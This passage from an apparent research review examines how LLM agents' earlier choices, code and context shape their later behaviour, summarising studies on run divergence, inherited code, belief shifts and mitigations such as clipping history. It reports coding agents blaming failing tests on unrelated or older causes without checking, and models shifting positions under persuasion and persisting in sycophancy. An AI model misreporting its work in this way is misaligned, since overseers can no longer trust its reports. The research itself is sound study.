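The last step tests whether an early difference survives evidence that should override it. Suppose a new test lowers the log-odds of finishing with Alder by 3 in both branches. The probability of finishing with Alder falls from 90% to 31% in the Alder branch and from 20% to 1% in the Birch branch. The difference in log-odds between the branches has not changed, but the gap in probability has shrunk from 70 percentage points to 30, which could be mistaken for reconvergence. An evaluator should report both scales and try evidence in each direction, since evidence that only favors Birch pushes both probabilities toward zero.

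Branches can also remain different for a good reason, because their files differ. Giving each branch's files to an agent with an empty context, as suggested earlier for inherited goal drift, shows how much of the difference comes from the files. The rest comes from the record, in the original agent's context, of how the work was done.

### How early repeated runs diverge

Most studies of repeated runs start every run from the beginning and look for where the runs first differ. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for documents, open them and answer. Each model averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question.

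The ten runs had diverged by the second step in 18.8% of cases. The rate was 50.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Agreement at the second step poorly predicted whether the majority answer would be correct. It scored between 0.49 and 0.60, depending on the model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

Mehta writes that the first search query largely determines the trajectory. Llama was less accurate on questions where its runs diverged early (71.7%) than on those where they diverged later (85.8%). Mehta notes that these observations cannot establish causes. Hard questions, for example, could cause both the early divergence and the errors.

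Mehta also found questions on which a model took at most two routes in ten runs and usually reached the same wrong answer. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors. Mehta attributes the errors to an early wrong action that commits the agent to a bad trajectory. But if nearly every run takes that action, the error reflects a stable tendency in the model rather than chance in one run. Arthur would call such a process ergodic, because different small events lead to the same result.

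*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. When runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases.

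That percentage is less striking than it sounds. The easy tasks took an average of 1.9 tool calls and the hard ones 3.0, so many runs had few later steps at which to diverge. First divergences also tend to come early even when the chance of separating is the same at every step. If that chance were 37%, for example, 60% of matching pairs (1 − 0.63²) would separate within two steps.

Many of these differences were also harmless. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but gave them different inputs, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Variation in the inputs did not predict whether the agents succeeded, but variation in the order and choice of tools did. Correctness was 90.2% where tool sequences were most consistent and 61.2% where they were less consistent. Two trajectories can therefore diverge at the first step and still reach equivalent end states.

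#### A split at the 94th token

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems and compared them token by token. Two runs of one model, DeepSWE-preview, typically diverged at the fifth token under its recommended sampling setting and at the 56th at temperature 0.

In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to make a component of Django, a web framework, easier to loop over. Their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the problem.

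If an agent solves a problem half the time, two runs will have opposite outcomes half the time, whatever their first different word. The small difference in wording may have grown into a large one here, but the opposite outcomes alone don't show that it did. To find out, an evaluator could restart the agent 50 times after "Let me search" and 50 times after "Let me check". Success rates of 30% and 70% would show that the wording mattered, while equal rates would show that later chance events decided the outcome.

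The study's success rates show how often equal starting points lead to different results. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so 37.4% had mixed outcomes. For the stronger Devstral-2, the mixed share was 27.1%. Neither figure shows when in a run the outcome was decided.

#### Why disagreement between runs is not enough

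Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a measure that looks ahead from a given state. It compares two independent runs from state *s* and adds up their expected disagreement over all future steps:

U(s, s) = E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

Here dₜ is 0 if the two actions at step *t* are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the comparison is unclear. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps get less weight.

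Even this measure cannot identify lock-in from the starting state alone. For example, three agents might each choose between two contradictory actions at every step. The first tosses a fair coin each time, the second tosses it once and repeats the result forever, and the third follows the Pólya urn. For all three, two independent runs disagree with probability 0.5 at each step, so when γ is 0.9, U is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

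Measuring U again from the state after the first choice distinguishes the three cases. U is still 5 for the agent that keeps tossing a coin, but it is 4.4 for the urn and 0 for the agent that repeats itself. None of the three studies of repeated runs did this form of branching. They show that runs diverge, often early, but not that the early differences caused the different outcomes or grew stronger over time.

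### Coding agents that build on their own work

Code is the clearest way for one choice to affect a later one without any record of a conversation. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, tested this in October 2026 with 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. An agent attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from its own. The request, agent and hidden tests were the same both times. Each task began in a fresh session, so only the code carried over.

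The experiment tested five coding systems with two models each and produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at later tasks. All ten combinations solved fewer tasks when they started from their own code, by an average of 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both attempts began with identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, a rough indication of how much results vary by chance.

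The table groups the later tasks by whether the code the agent inherited passed the tests for all the earlier tasks. "Everything works" means the agent solved the new task and all the earlier tests passed.

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | Everything works, from developers' code | Everything works, from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
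| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the two groups are weighted by size, cases where the agent inherited a failure account for about 92% of the 5.6-point loss. When the inherited code passed every earlier test, the loss was 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Without the tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, and a few that could not be checked, the agent was 2.7 points ahead on the stricter measure (−0.5 to +6.1).

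In one case, a failure spread from one task to the next. An agent had to add a function that reads a software patch from a string. The developers had treated the string like an open file, but the agent split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and its code failed hidden tests. In the next task, a fresh session had to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent read the faulty code, reused the same method and failed again. This session began without the earlier answer in its context, so the error carried over through the project's code.

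Code that passes its current tests can still cause later tasks to fail. In another project, an agent corrected only the lines its task required, while the developers had made the same correction throughout the file. Both versions passed two rounds of tests. Code added later relied on the wider correction, so a third task succeeded when it started from the developers' version but failed eight of ten tests when it started from the agent's.

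Pan and colleagues compare each agent's code with developers' code, rather than comparing two possible histories of one agent. The cases that passed all earlier tests also seem to have been easier, given the 54.3% success rate from developers' code, so starting from agent-written code might still lower success rates on harder projects. A stricter branching test would take one successful and one failed attempt by the same agent at the first task, then run many continuations from each. It could also show the agent the failing tests in both branches. The agents in this study weren't shown failing tests, so their failure to make repairs doesn't show that they would have resisted a correction.

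Inherited code sometimes helped. In an exploratory analysis, agents were more likely to succeed from their own code alone, and used fewer tokens, when their earlier changes had touched functions that the next task needed.

#### Keeping the session as well as the code

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, kept each agent in one continuous session, so both its conversation and its code carried over between stages. Ten agents worked on 73 tasks, each of which involved developing one software feature over two to ten stages. The agents received the requirements one stage at a time and never learned whether their code had passed the hidden tests for a stage.

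The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but the whole feature worked at the end of 28.5% of runs. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, these rates were 83.6% and 49.3%. New behaviour worked in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage, compared with 22.6% of those that followed a failed one.

This gap of 47.6 points combines the effect of the earlier failure with differences between tasks and agents. Comparing agents at the same stage of the same task reduced it only slightly, to 43.6 points (72.6% against 29.0%). That comparison controls for task difficulty but not for agent ability, and weaker agents are more likely to fail one stage and the next. Running the same agent many times on the same task would control for both.

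Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that earlier failures matter. They had three language models examine the runs, and by majority vote the models attributed 72.9% of later failures at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage. A human reviewer agreed with the majority in all 90 cases checked. Among runs that had passed every earlier stage, the success rate did not decline in later stages, so length alone does not explain the failures.

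A failure can affect the next stage without having a lasting effect, as in Page's distinction between outcome dependence and equilibrium dependence. If the success rate were always 70.2% after a success and 22.6% after a failure, regardless of older history, an early failure would lower the chance of success by 47.6 points at the next stage, 23 at the one after and 11 at the third. The predicted failure rate would fall from 77% to 62% over those three stages. The actual runs recovered less, with an average of 85.1% of the remaining stages failing after a run's first failure. Some of that difference may come from hard tasks and from stages that broke older behaviour, which are also included in the 85.1%.

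Of the 525 runs with a failed stage, only 14 ended with the whole feature working, mainly because the agents didn't notice the earlier error. They missed it in 94.9% of stages after a failure, and repaired it in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice it. If they had been defending their past work, they would more often have noticed the error and left it alone.

The agents' own tests were little help. Of the stages that followed a failed stage, 713 ended with the agent's final test passing, but the new behaviour worked in only 24.5% of these. When the final test failed, agents said the failure was unrelated to their changes or older than them in 321 of 367 cases, but they checked this by running the test on the starting code in only 23.

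#### Code that becomes harder to extend

Early design decisions can also make code more complicated without breaking it. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 agents built programs from scratch and then extended them over three to eight rounds. As in Pan and colleagues' study, each round began without the earlier conversation. The instructions specified only what the program should do, so the agents chose its internal design. In one problem, the program first had to search Python files and later handle five more languages. An agent that built its first version around Python alone would have to rewrite much of it.

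The researchers measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions, those with more than 10 independent paths. They gave each function a weight equal to its number of independent paths times the square root of its number of lines. For example, a function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 160, and four functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a combined weight of 80. If a program consists of these five functions, only the first has more than 10 paths, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

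Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-maintained projects. The share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5% of runs. Instructions to avoid common kinds of bad code made both measures start lower but generally did not slow their growth.

A decline that appears in most runs does not by itself show path dependence, because the code might become equally tangled whatever the first design was. Orlanski and colleagues could test for path dependence by giving one agent two working first versions, one built around Python and one built for many languages, and running the remaining rounds from each. It's also unclear how much the tangled code harms later work. Pan and colleagues found that neither the size nor the complexity of an agent's earlier change predicted when it would hinder the next task, although they had only 36 such cases to analyse.

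### Beliefs that shift as context accumulates

An agent can also move away from its starting point without leaving any files behind. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them an activity that added text to their context, and then asked again. In one activity, two models with opposing views debated a moral dilemma or a safety question. In another, one model tried to change another's mind over ten rounds. For political questions, models either read long documents or did research on the web.

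The table shows how often a model's stated position changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts and research.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
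| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The models also changed their choices between tools that implied a position, such as disposable or reusable cutlery. These changes did not always match the changes in stated position. GPT-5 changed its stated position after research in only 1.7% of cases but its choice of action in 9.9%.

None of these shifts can be attributed to the model's own output alone. Its early turns in a debate argue for the view it already holds, so self-anchoring should make it less likely to change. It shifted anyway, in response to another model's arguments. Once a model concedes a point, the concession becomes part of its record and could lead it to shift further, but the experiment did not separate this effect from the effect of the other model's arguments.

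Reading and research also mix outside material with the model's own words, since the reading prompt asked for a summary and the research agent wrote summaries and a report. A model might shift because of the documents, what it wrote about them, or both. In all six models, research changed stated positions less than reading did, even though it involved the most choice and writing by the model. This gives no sign that self-written text has a strong effect, though the research agents also collected shorter excerpts.

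Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each question to test which part of the reading mattered. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases before masking and 83% to 90% afterwards. They concluded that the broader framing of a text matters more than specific relevant facts. But the 50 most relevant sentences on their own also changed Grok 4's position in 90% of cases, so either part of the text appears to have been enough. This test used only ten survey topics and three texts on each political side.

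An experimenter could isolate the effect of a model's own output by giving every model the same document, followed by its own summary, the same summary attributed to another model, or neutral text. Asking the same question twice without giving the model anything to read would show how many answers change by chance.

A different experiment would test path dependence directly. Two copies of a model would read the same conservative and progressive books in opposite orders and state a position after each book. Because both would have read the same evidence by the end, a lasting difference between their positions would come from the reading order or from the positions they stated along the way. Repeating the experiment without asking for positions until the end would separate these two causes.

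## Finding out why models follow their own history

An agent that stays with Alder because its earlier choice is in the context might be copying text, keeping its answers consistent, or wrongly inferring from its own choice that Alder is better. Researchers have looked for the cause in how developers train models and in what a model computes as it reads its history.

### Treating one's own action as evidence

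A language model learns mainly by predicting text that people wrote. Those people often knew things they didn't write down, so their actions are evidence about those things. If an experienced developer picks Alder, a reader can infer that something about the project suits Alder. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed what goes wrong when a model draws the same inference from an action it generated itself.

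Suppose a project suits either Alder or Birch, with a probability of 0.5 each, and the model cannot tell which. An expert who knows the project would pick Alder with probability 0.8 if it suits Alder and 0.2 if it suits Birch. After an expert picks Alder, the probability that the project suits Alder is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If the model makes the pick itself, without the expert's knowledge, it picks Alder half the time whichever library suits the project. Its pick is then no evidence at all:

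(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

A model that treats its own random pick as an expert's choice moves to 0.8 without having learned anything. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, which means counting the action's results as evidence but not the fact that it took the action.

The error reinforces itself. When the model's belief in Alder is 0.8, it predicts that an expert would pick Alder with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it picks Alder again with that probability. A second Alder pick raises its belief to 0.94. Without outside information, the model's belief would approach certainty in Alder in half of all runs and in Birch in the other half, regardless of which library suits the project.

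Feedback does not always correct this. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player with five levers, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their imagined expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the player pulls lever 3 and gets nothing, the odds that lever 3 is the best, rather than any particular other lever, should fall to a third of their previous value. But a deluded player also counts its own pull as six-to-one evidence for lever 3, so the odds double after a failure.

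In one simulated run, the deluded player pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although only five rounds paid out and lever 1 was the best. It ended mostly on a wrong lever in two of the three runs shown. When the player treated its past pulls as interventions, it had settled on lever 1 by the end of all three runs. These six runs illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it occurs, and the player was a simple probability model rather than a language model.

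The delusion depends on a fact the prompt doesn't show. If the prompt already shows which library suits the project, an expert's pick adds no information, and both calculations give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the problem to be negligible when observations are informative enough. This makes the explanation testable, and one earlier result counts against it. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's first answer kept its influence even when the prompt contained all the facts.

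Training can teach a model not to draw false conclusions from its own actions. In one method, the model acts, an expert who knows a fact hidden from the model shows what they would have done at that point, and the model learns to predict the expert's action. Recordings of experts generally can't teach this, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model departs from the recording. Reinforcement learning on the model's own actions should also help in principle, because a model that draws these false conclusions earns less reward.

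### The copycat problem

A system can learn to copy previous actions without inferring any hidden facts. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by predicting an expert's actions. Their example is a driver who brakes at a red light and accelerates when it turns green. If the driver switches from braking to accelerating once in a recording of 200 frames, a system that always repeats the driver's previous action makes only one mistake. It scores almost perfectly in training, but on the road it would stay stopped after the light turned green.

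Wen and colleagues proposed that this copycat problem occurs only when the expert's consecutive actions are strongly related and the system can recover the previous action from its input. Records of computer work often meet the first condition, since people open several files or run several searches in a row. An agent's context easily meets the second, because it lists earlier actions word for word.

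They tested the idea on six simulated robots, giving each imitator the current and previous observations. They then trained a separate network to predict each next action from the previous nine. For all six robots, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. Robots whose actions were more predictable tended to earn less reward, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

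Earlier studies had found that giving a system a longer history could improve its predictions of new expert recordings but make it perform worse when it acted on its own. A developer who tests an agent only on how well it predicts recorded actions could therefore miss the problem.

### Continuing without a task

If training rewards a model for continuing a familiar sequence, the model may pay too little attention to the user's request. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* tested this by replacing the task description with "xxxx" at 400 points in recorded runs. The models could act or ask the user a question. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in simulated science experiments and 94.6% in an online shop.

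GPT-5.6 Sol was much more likely to act when the context strongly suggested a next step. In the household, it acted in 99.7% of responses in such contexts, for example when the agent had just picked up an object and reached a closed safe. It acted in only 28.9% of responses when the agent still had to choose an object or a destination.

In one shopping run, the previous action had selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated a goal, reasoned "assuming 'grey' was the intended constraint (otherwise why click it?)", and bought the curtains. Ortega and colleagues warn about this inference, which would be a delusion if the click were arbitrary. Here the click probably did reflect the user's request, because the history came from a run with a readable task.

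The researchers also fine-tuned seven models on recorded runs and tracked their attention, the weights that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation. Attention to the task description generally fell during training, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention weights do not show how much a model relies on a piece of text, so the researchers also ran a more informative test, in which they changed only the task, making the recorded action wrong. In most settings, further training still made the models more likely to take that action.

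Restating the task did not solve the problem. One model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original recording. In a smaller test on Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning also reduced attention to the task and increased unsuitable actions.

The researchers then penalised a model during fine-tuning if a recorded response became less dependent on the task than it had been at the start. This reduced the unsuitable actions in Qwen3-8B and raised its average success on new kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%, which supports the idea that training contributes to the problem. But it does not show how much comes from the agent's own past actions, because the current screen can also suggest the next step. An experimenter could test this by keeping the screen the same and changing only the recorded actions.

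### One direction in the activations of 22 models

Looking inside a model can show which computation carries an earlier answer forward. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to about 73 billion parameters. The experiment used 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and lawyers, with six yes-or-no questions about each. Pairing each question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, gave 3,600 pairs.

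In the main version, the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn as the answer to "Is chess a sport?", then asked a second question, such as "Is chess physically demanding?". The two versions of each conversation differed in exactly one token. The coupling between the questions is the difference in the log-odds of the second answer:

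coupling = log-odds of "yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after "No".

If a model says chess is demanding with probability 0.60 after a first answer of "Yes" and 0.45 after "No", the log-odds are 0.41 and −0.20, and the coupling is their difference, 0.61. Changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B.

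The coupling was often negative, meaning a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. A negative coupling can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport might deny that it is mainly a hobby. Copying the word "yes" cannot explain a negative coupling, but it remains a plausible explanation for Qwen3-0.6B, where every pair had a positive coupling.

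#### Finding and removing the direction

As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network reads and updates that list. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Armstrong located the record of the first answer in this space.

1. Run the conversation up to the first answer, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and save the lists at the answer token.
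2. Subtract the "No" list from the "Yes" list. The result is that question's commitment direction.
3. Average the directions from many questions to get one direction shared across topics.
4. At every token, across a band of layers, set the component along the shared direction to its average value in ordinary text and leave everything else unchanged.
5. Measure how much of the coupling remains for subjects that played no part in choosing the direction or the layers.

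Removing the shared direction left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left 75% to 106%. The shared direction therefore accounts for most of the coupling. The similarity between two questions' directions also predicted their coupling, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85.

The same direction worked for questions about food, animals, hobbies and professions. This is more informative than the model's reduced sensitivity to whether it answered "Yes" or "No", which is unsurprising once the difference between them is erased. However, the direction may represent more than commitment. Even when Armstrong left the first token alone, which avoided most damage to the models' general abilities, removing the direction changed 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to questions asked on their own and 34% of Qwen3-4B's. In these models, the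 direction seems to carry part of a general tendency to answer yes or no.

#### How the reading of the direction varies

The same record can affect later answers differently in different models. In the base models and the three smallest instruction-tuned models, the ten most important attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, could reproduce the whole coupling. In the models with 70 to 73 billion parameters, the top ten reproduced only 28% to 40% of it, so a mechanism found in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

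Training models to follow instructions also changed which way the direction pushed the second answer. Armstrong moved each model's internal state a fixed distance towards "Yes" and counted the questions where this made "yes" less likely. The table compares the base models with the trained versions.

| Model | Questions pushed the opposite way, base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 49% |
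| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3 4B, later release | 0% | 96% |

The prompt alone can have a similar effect. In the later release of Qwen3 4B, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling when the model answered as a survey respondent, compared with 81% when the prompt called it a helpful assistant. Five other models tested in both roles changed much less. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent's history effect will persist after a new release or a rewritten system prompt.

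The survey role also makes it harder to call the effect an error. If the model is playing a random adult, its first answer gives information about which adult it is playing, and a consistent character should take that into account. Armstrong did not test the same answer attributed to another author, so the effect may not be specific to a model's own turns. The test also used inserted one-word answers to short survey questions, and an agent that has written its own plan and built on it for hours may store and use that history differently.

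### Whether persistent behaviour is a geometric trap

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked for a common pattern in three behaviours: wrong answers to factual questions, refusals and sycophancy. For each of three open-weight models and six datasets, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns. They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends on the present one. Here the state is whether the behaviour occurred in a turn. Their measure of persistence is

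trace = P(present | present last time) + P(absent | absent last time).

If the previous turn makes no difference, the trace is 1. The amount above 1 is the increase in the behaviour's probability when it also occurred in the previous turn. The average trace was 1.31. On one set of harmful requests it was 1.57, so a refusal was 57 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after an answer.

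Simhi and colleagues had arranged the questions so that similar ones were next to each other. Similar requests tend to get similar responses even if the model has no memory of the previous one, which is what Heckman called spurious state dependence. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the average trace fell to 1.06. They interpret this as a sign that a change of topic weakens the influence of the past, but the trace would also fall if much of the original persistence came from the order of the questions.

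A further test on Llama 3.1 8B compared responses to the same question after turns with and without the behaviour. The difference was about 3 percentage points for wrong answers, 5 to 17 for refusals and 13 to 20 for sycophancy. This is better evidence that the model's earlier responses affect its later ones, but the earlier questions still differed between conversations and could have influenced the response directly, however the model had answered them.

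#### The angle between internal states

The geometric measure uses the model's internal state at the first token of each answer. Simhi and colleagues averaged these states separately for turns with and without a behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for wrong answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78).

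Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not show that the angle causes the persistence. Refusal scores high on both measures and factual error scores low on both, so much of the correlation could reflect the difference between these two behaviours. Refusals could have a large angle because they are a distinct kind of response, and a high trace because similar harmful requests tend to be refused.

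The shuffled conversations are stronger evidence against a trap. Most of the persistence disappeared even though the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle is not enough to keep a model in one behaviour.

They also found that when a behaviour started or stopped, the internal state rotated by only 77% of the full angle on average, as if part of the earlier state remained. But behaviour may change most often on borderline questions, whose internal states could lie between the two averages regardless of history. An experimenter could test the trap by prefilling either a refusal or an answer to the same earlier question, then rotating the internal state across the angle. If the trap is real, the rotation should cancel the effect of the prefilled turn.

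### Commitment within a single decision

A model can also follow its own earlier reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through a small grid to collect a key and open a door. The researchers defined commitment as the point after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. The median decision reached that point 49% of the way through the reasoning, after the preferred move had changed an average of six times. When the model also committed to a move explicitly in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

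New understanding of the grid rarely explained why the model changed its preferred move. The researchers asked it six factual questions about its situation at many points in its reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes of preferred move coincided with an answer switching between right and wrong.

They also transplanted reasoning from one decision into the prompt for another. The model could still see the correct grid, but it gave the move favoured by the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made in that grid. Adding one sentence that said the second-choice move was correct could also redirect the model. This always worked when the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and still worked in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The written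 reasoning therefore influences the decision and is not just a report of it.

Editing the model's activations had much less effect. A direction associated with a move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction. Replacing the whole internal state of up to 12 tokens worked in 20.8% of cases at best. This is compatible with Armstrong's result, because Armstrong edited every token across a band of layers, whereas these edits left the earlier reasoning intact for the model to read again.

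The prompts in this study contained no earlier moves, so the results concern commitment within one decision and don't show that an agent will defend that decision in the next turn. They do suggest why a saved rationale could matter more than a record of the choice alone, since text that argues for a move can influence the model more than its current observations do.

### Which explanations compete

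Some of these accounts answer different questions, so they can all be true. Training could teach a model to treat its own actions as evidence, and the model could do this through a direction in its activations. Its written reasoning could then strengthen the effect within each decision. The accounts compete only where they give different reasons why a recorded choice has any effect.

Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns a first choice of Alder or Birch and then changes the test in three ways. In the third change, the agent must choose between two map libraries, Cedar and Dogwood. Experienced developers usually pair Alder with Cedar and Birch with Dogwood. The table shows what should happen to the effect of the first choice under each explanation if no other explanation applied.

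| Change to the test | Own choice treated as evidence | Copying earlier text | Consistency with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context gains a full comparison of Alder and Birch | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| A well-informed colleague made the first choice | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| The agent chooses a map library | Alder favours Cedar | No effect | Alder may favour Cedar |

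Existing results do not all support the same explanation. Gemma's first answer lost its influence when Kumaran and colleagues attributed it to another model, which fits consistency best. The repeated tool calls in *Feedback That Backfires* fit copying. Armstrong's negative couplings rule out literal copying as the only cause but could fit either of the other explanations. The cause may well differ across models and tasks.

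In an open-weight model, the evaluator could repeat all three tests after removing Armstrong's shared direction. If a stated answer no longer had an effect but the model still repeated tool calls, the two behaviors would depend at least partly on different computations.

Separating the training explanations requires control over the training data. A researcher could train one copy of a small model on each of two sets of expert recordings that contain the same actions in the same proportions. In the first set, the experts would know a fact that the model cannot see, and in the second, they would choose at random. Each expert would use every button only once, so that repeating the last action never helped. If only the first copy then continued the sequence that matched its own random first press, it would have learned to treat its own action as evidence of the hidden fact. A third set, in which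 experts often repeated an action for reasons visible on the screen, would show whether copying can arise without a hidden fact.

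## Reducing unwanted dependence on earlier choices

A developer can weaken a history effect by changing the agent's context, the model's training, the memory kept between tasks, or the rule for ending a run. Each change can also discard history the agent needs. Editing the model's internal state carries a different risk, since removing Armstrong's shared direction also changed many answers small models gave to standalone questions.

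### Changing the context

The simplest change is to hide the model's earlier replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tested this on 2,973 finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. The researchers kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve actions but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because a final program often builds on earlier drafts.

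On tasks with a right or wrong answer, hiding the replies rescued 50.9% of the failed conversations and spoiled 14.7% of the successful ones. If those rates held for an agent that fails on a fraction *f* of its tasks, hiding its replies would help only when

0.509*f* > 0.147(1 − *f*), that is, when *f* > 0.22.

An agent that already succeeds 90% of the time would drop to about 82%. Chance variation between runs probably accounts for part of both rates.

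The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. On average, 31.5% of these edits improved the score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% lowered it. A reply's recency hardly predicted the effect of replacing it, so deleting the oldest replies would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested milder cuts to the history on real chats with four models, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often worked as well as the full history with about an eighth of the context. Deleting the whole history made the answers substantially worse, although 36.4% of users' messages made sense on their own. If a user writes "The second one is not working" about a list of references, the model needs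 to see that list.

The earlier replies in the main experiment came from the original chats, so the models were mostly reading replies they had not written. The results therefore show how little history many chats need, but they are weaker evidence about self-anchoring.

#### Conversational inertia and clipping

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act over many rounds, each made up of one message from the environment and one response. It defines "conversational inertia" as a model's tendency to imitate its earlier responses as if they were worked examples. When a model writes the tenth token of a response, for instance, it attends unusually strongly to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier responses. Attention to earlier responses also grew as the conversation got longer, while attention to the environment's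 messages stayed about the same.

An agent's responses often share a format, so matching positions may simply hold the same kind of word, such as the name of an action. Wan and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this attention pattern causes poor performance.

They compared four ways of managing the context on eight tasks, including a maze, household chores, online shopping and crafting.

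- **Full history** keeps every round.
- **A sliding window** keeps the latest six rounds.
- **Clipping** lets the history grow to 12 rounds, then deletes all but the latest one and starts again.
- **Summarising** clips in the same way but adds a summary of what it deletes.

Clipping and the sliding window show the model about six rounds on average. The table gives average scores over the eight tasks.

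| Model, without extra training | Full history | Sliding window | Summarising | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

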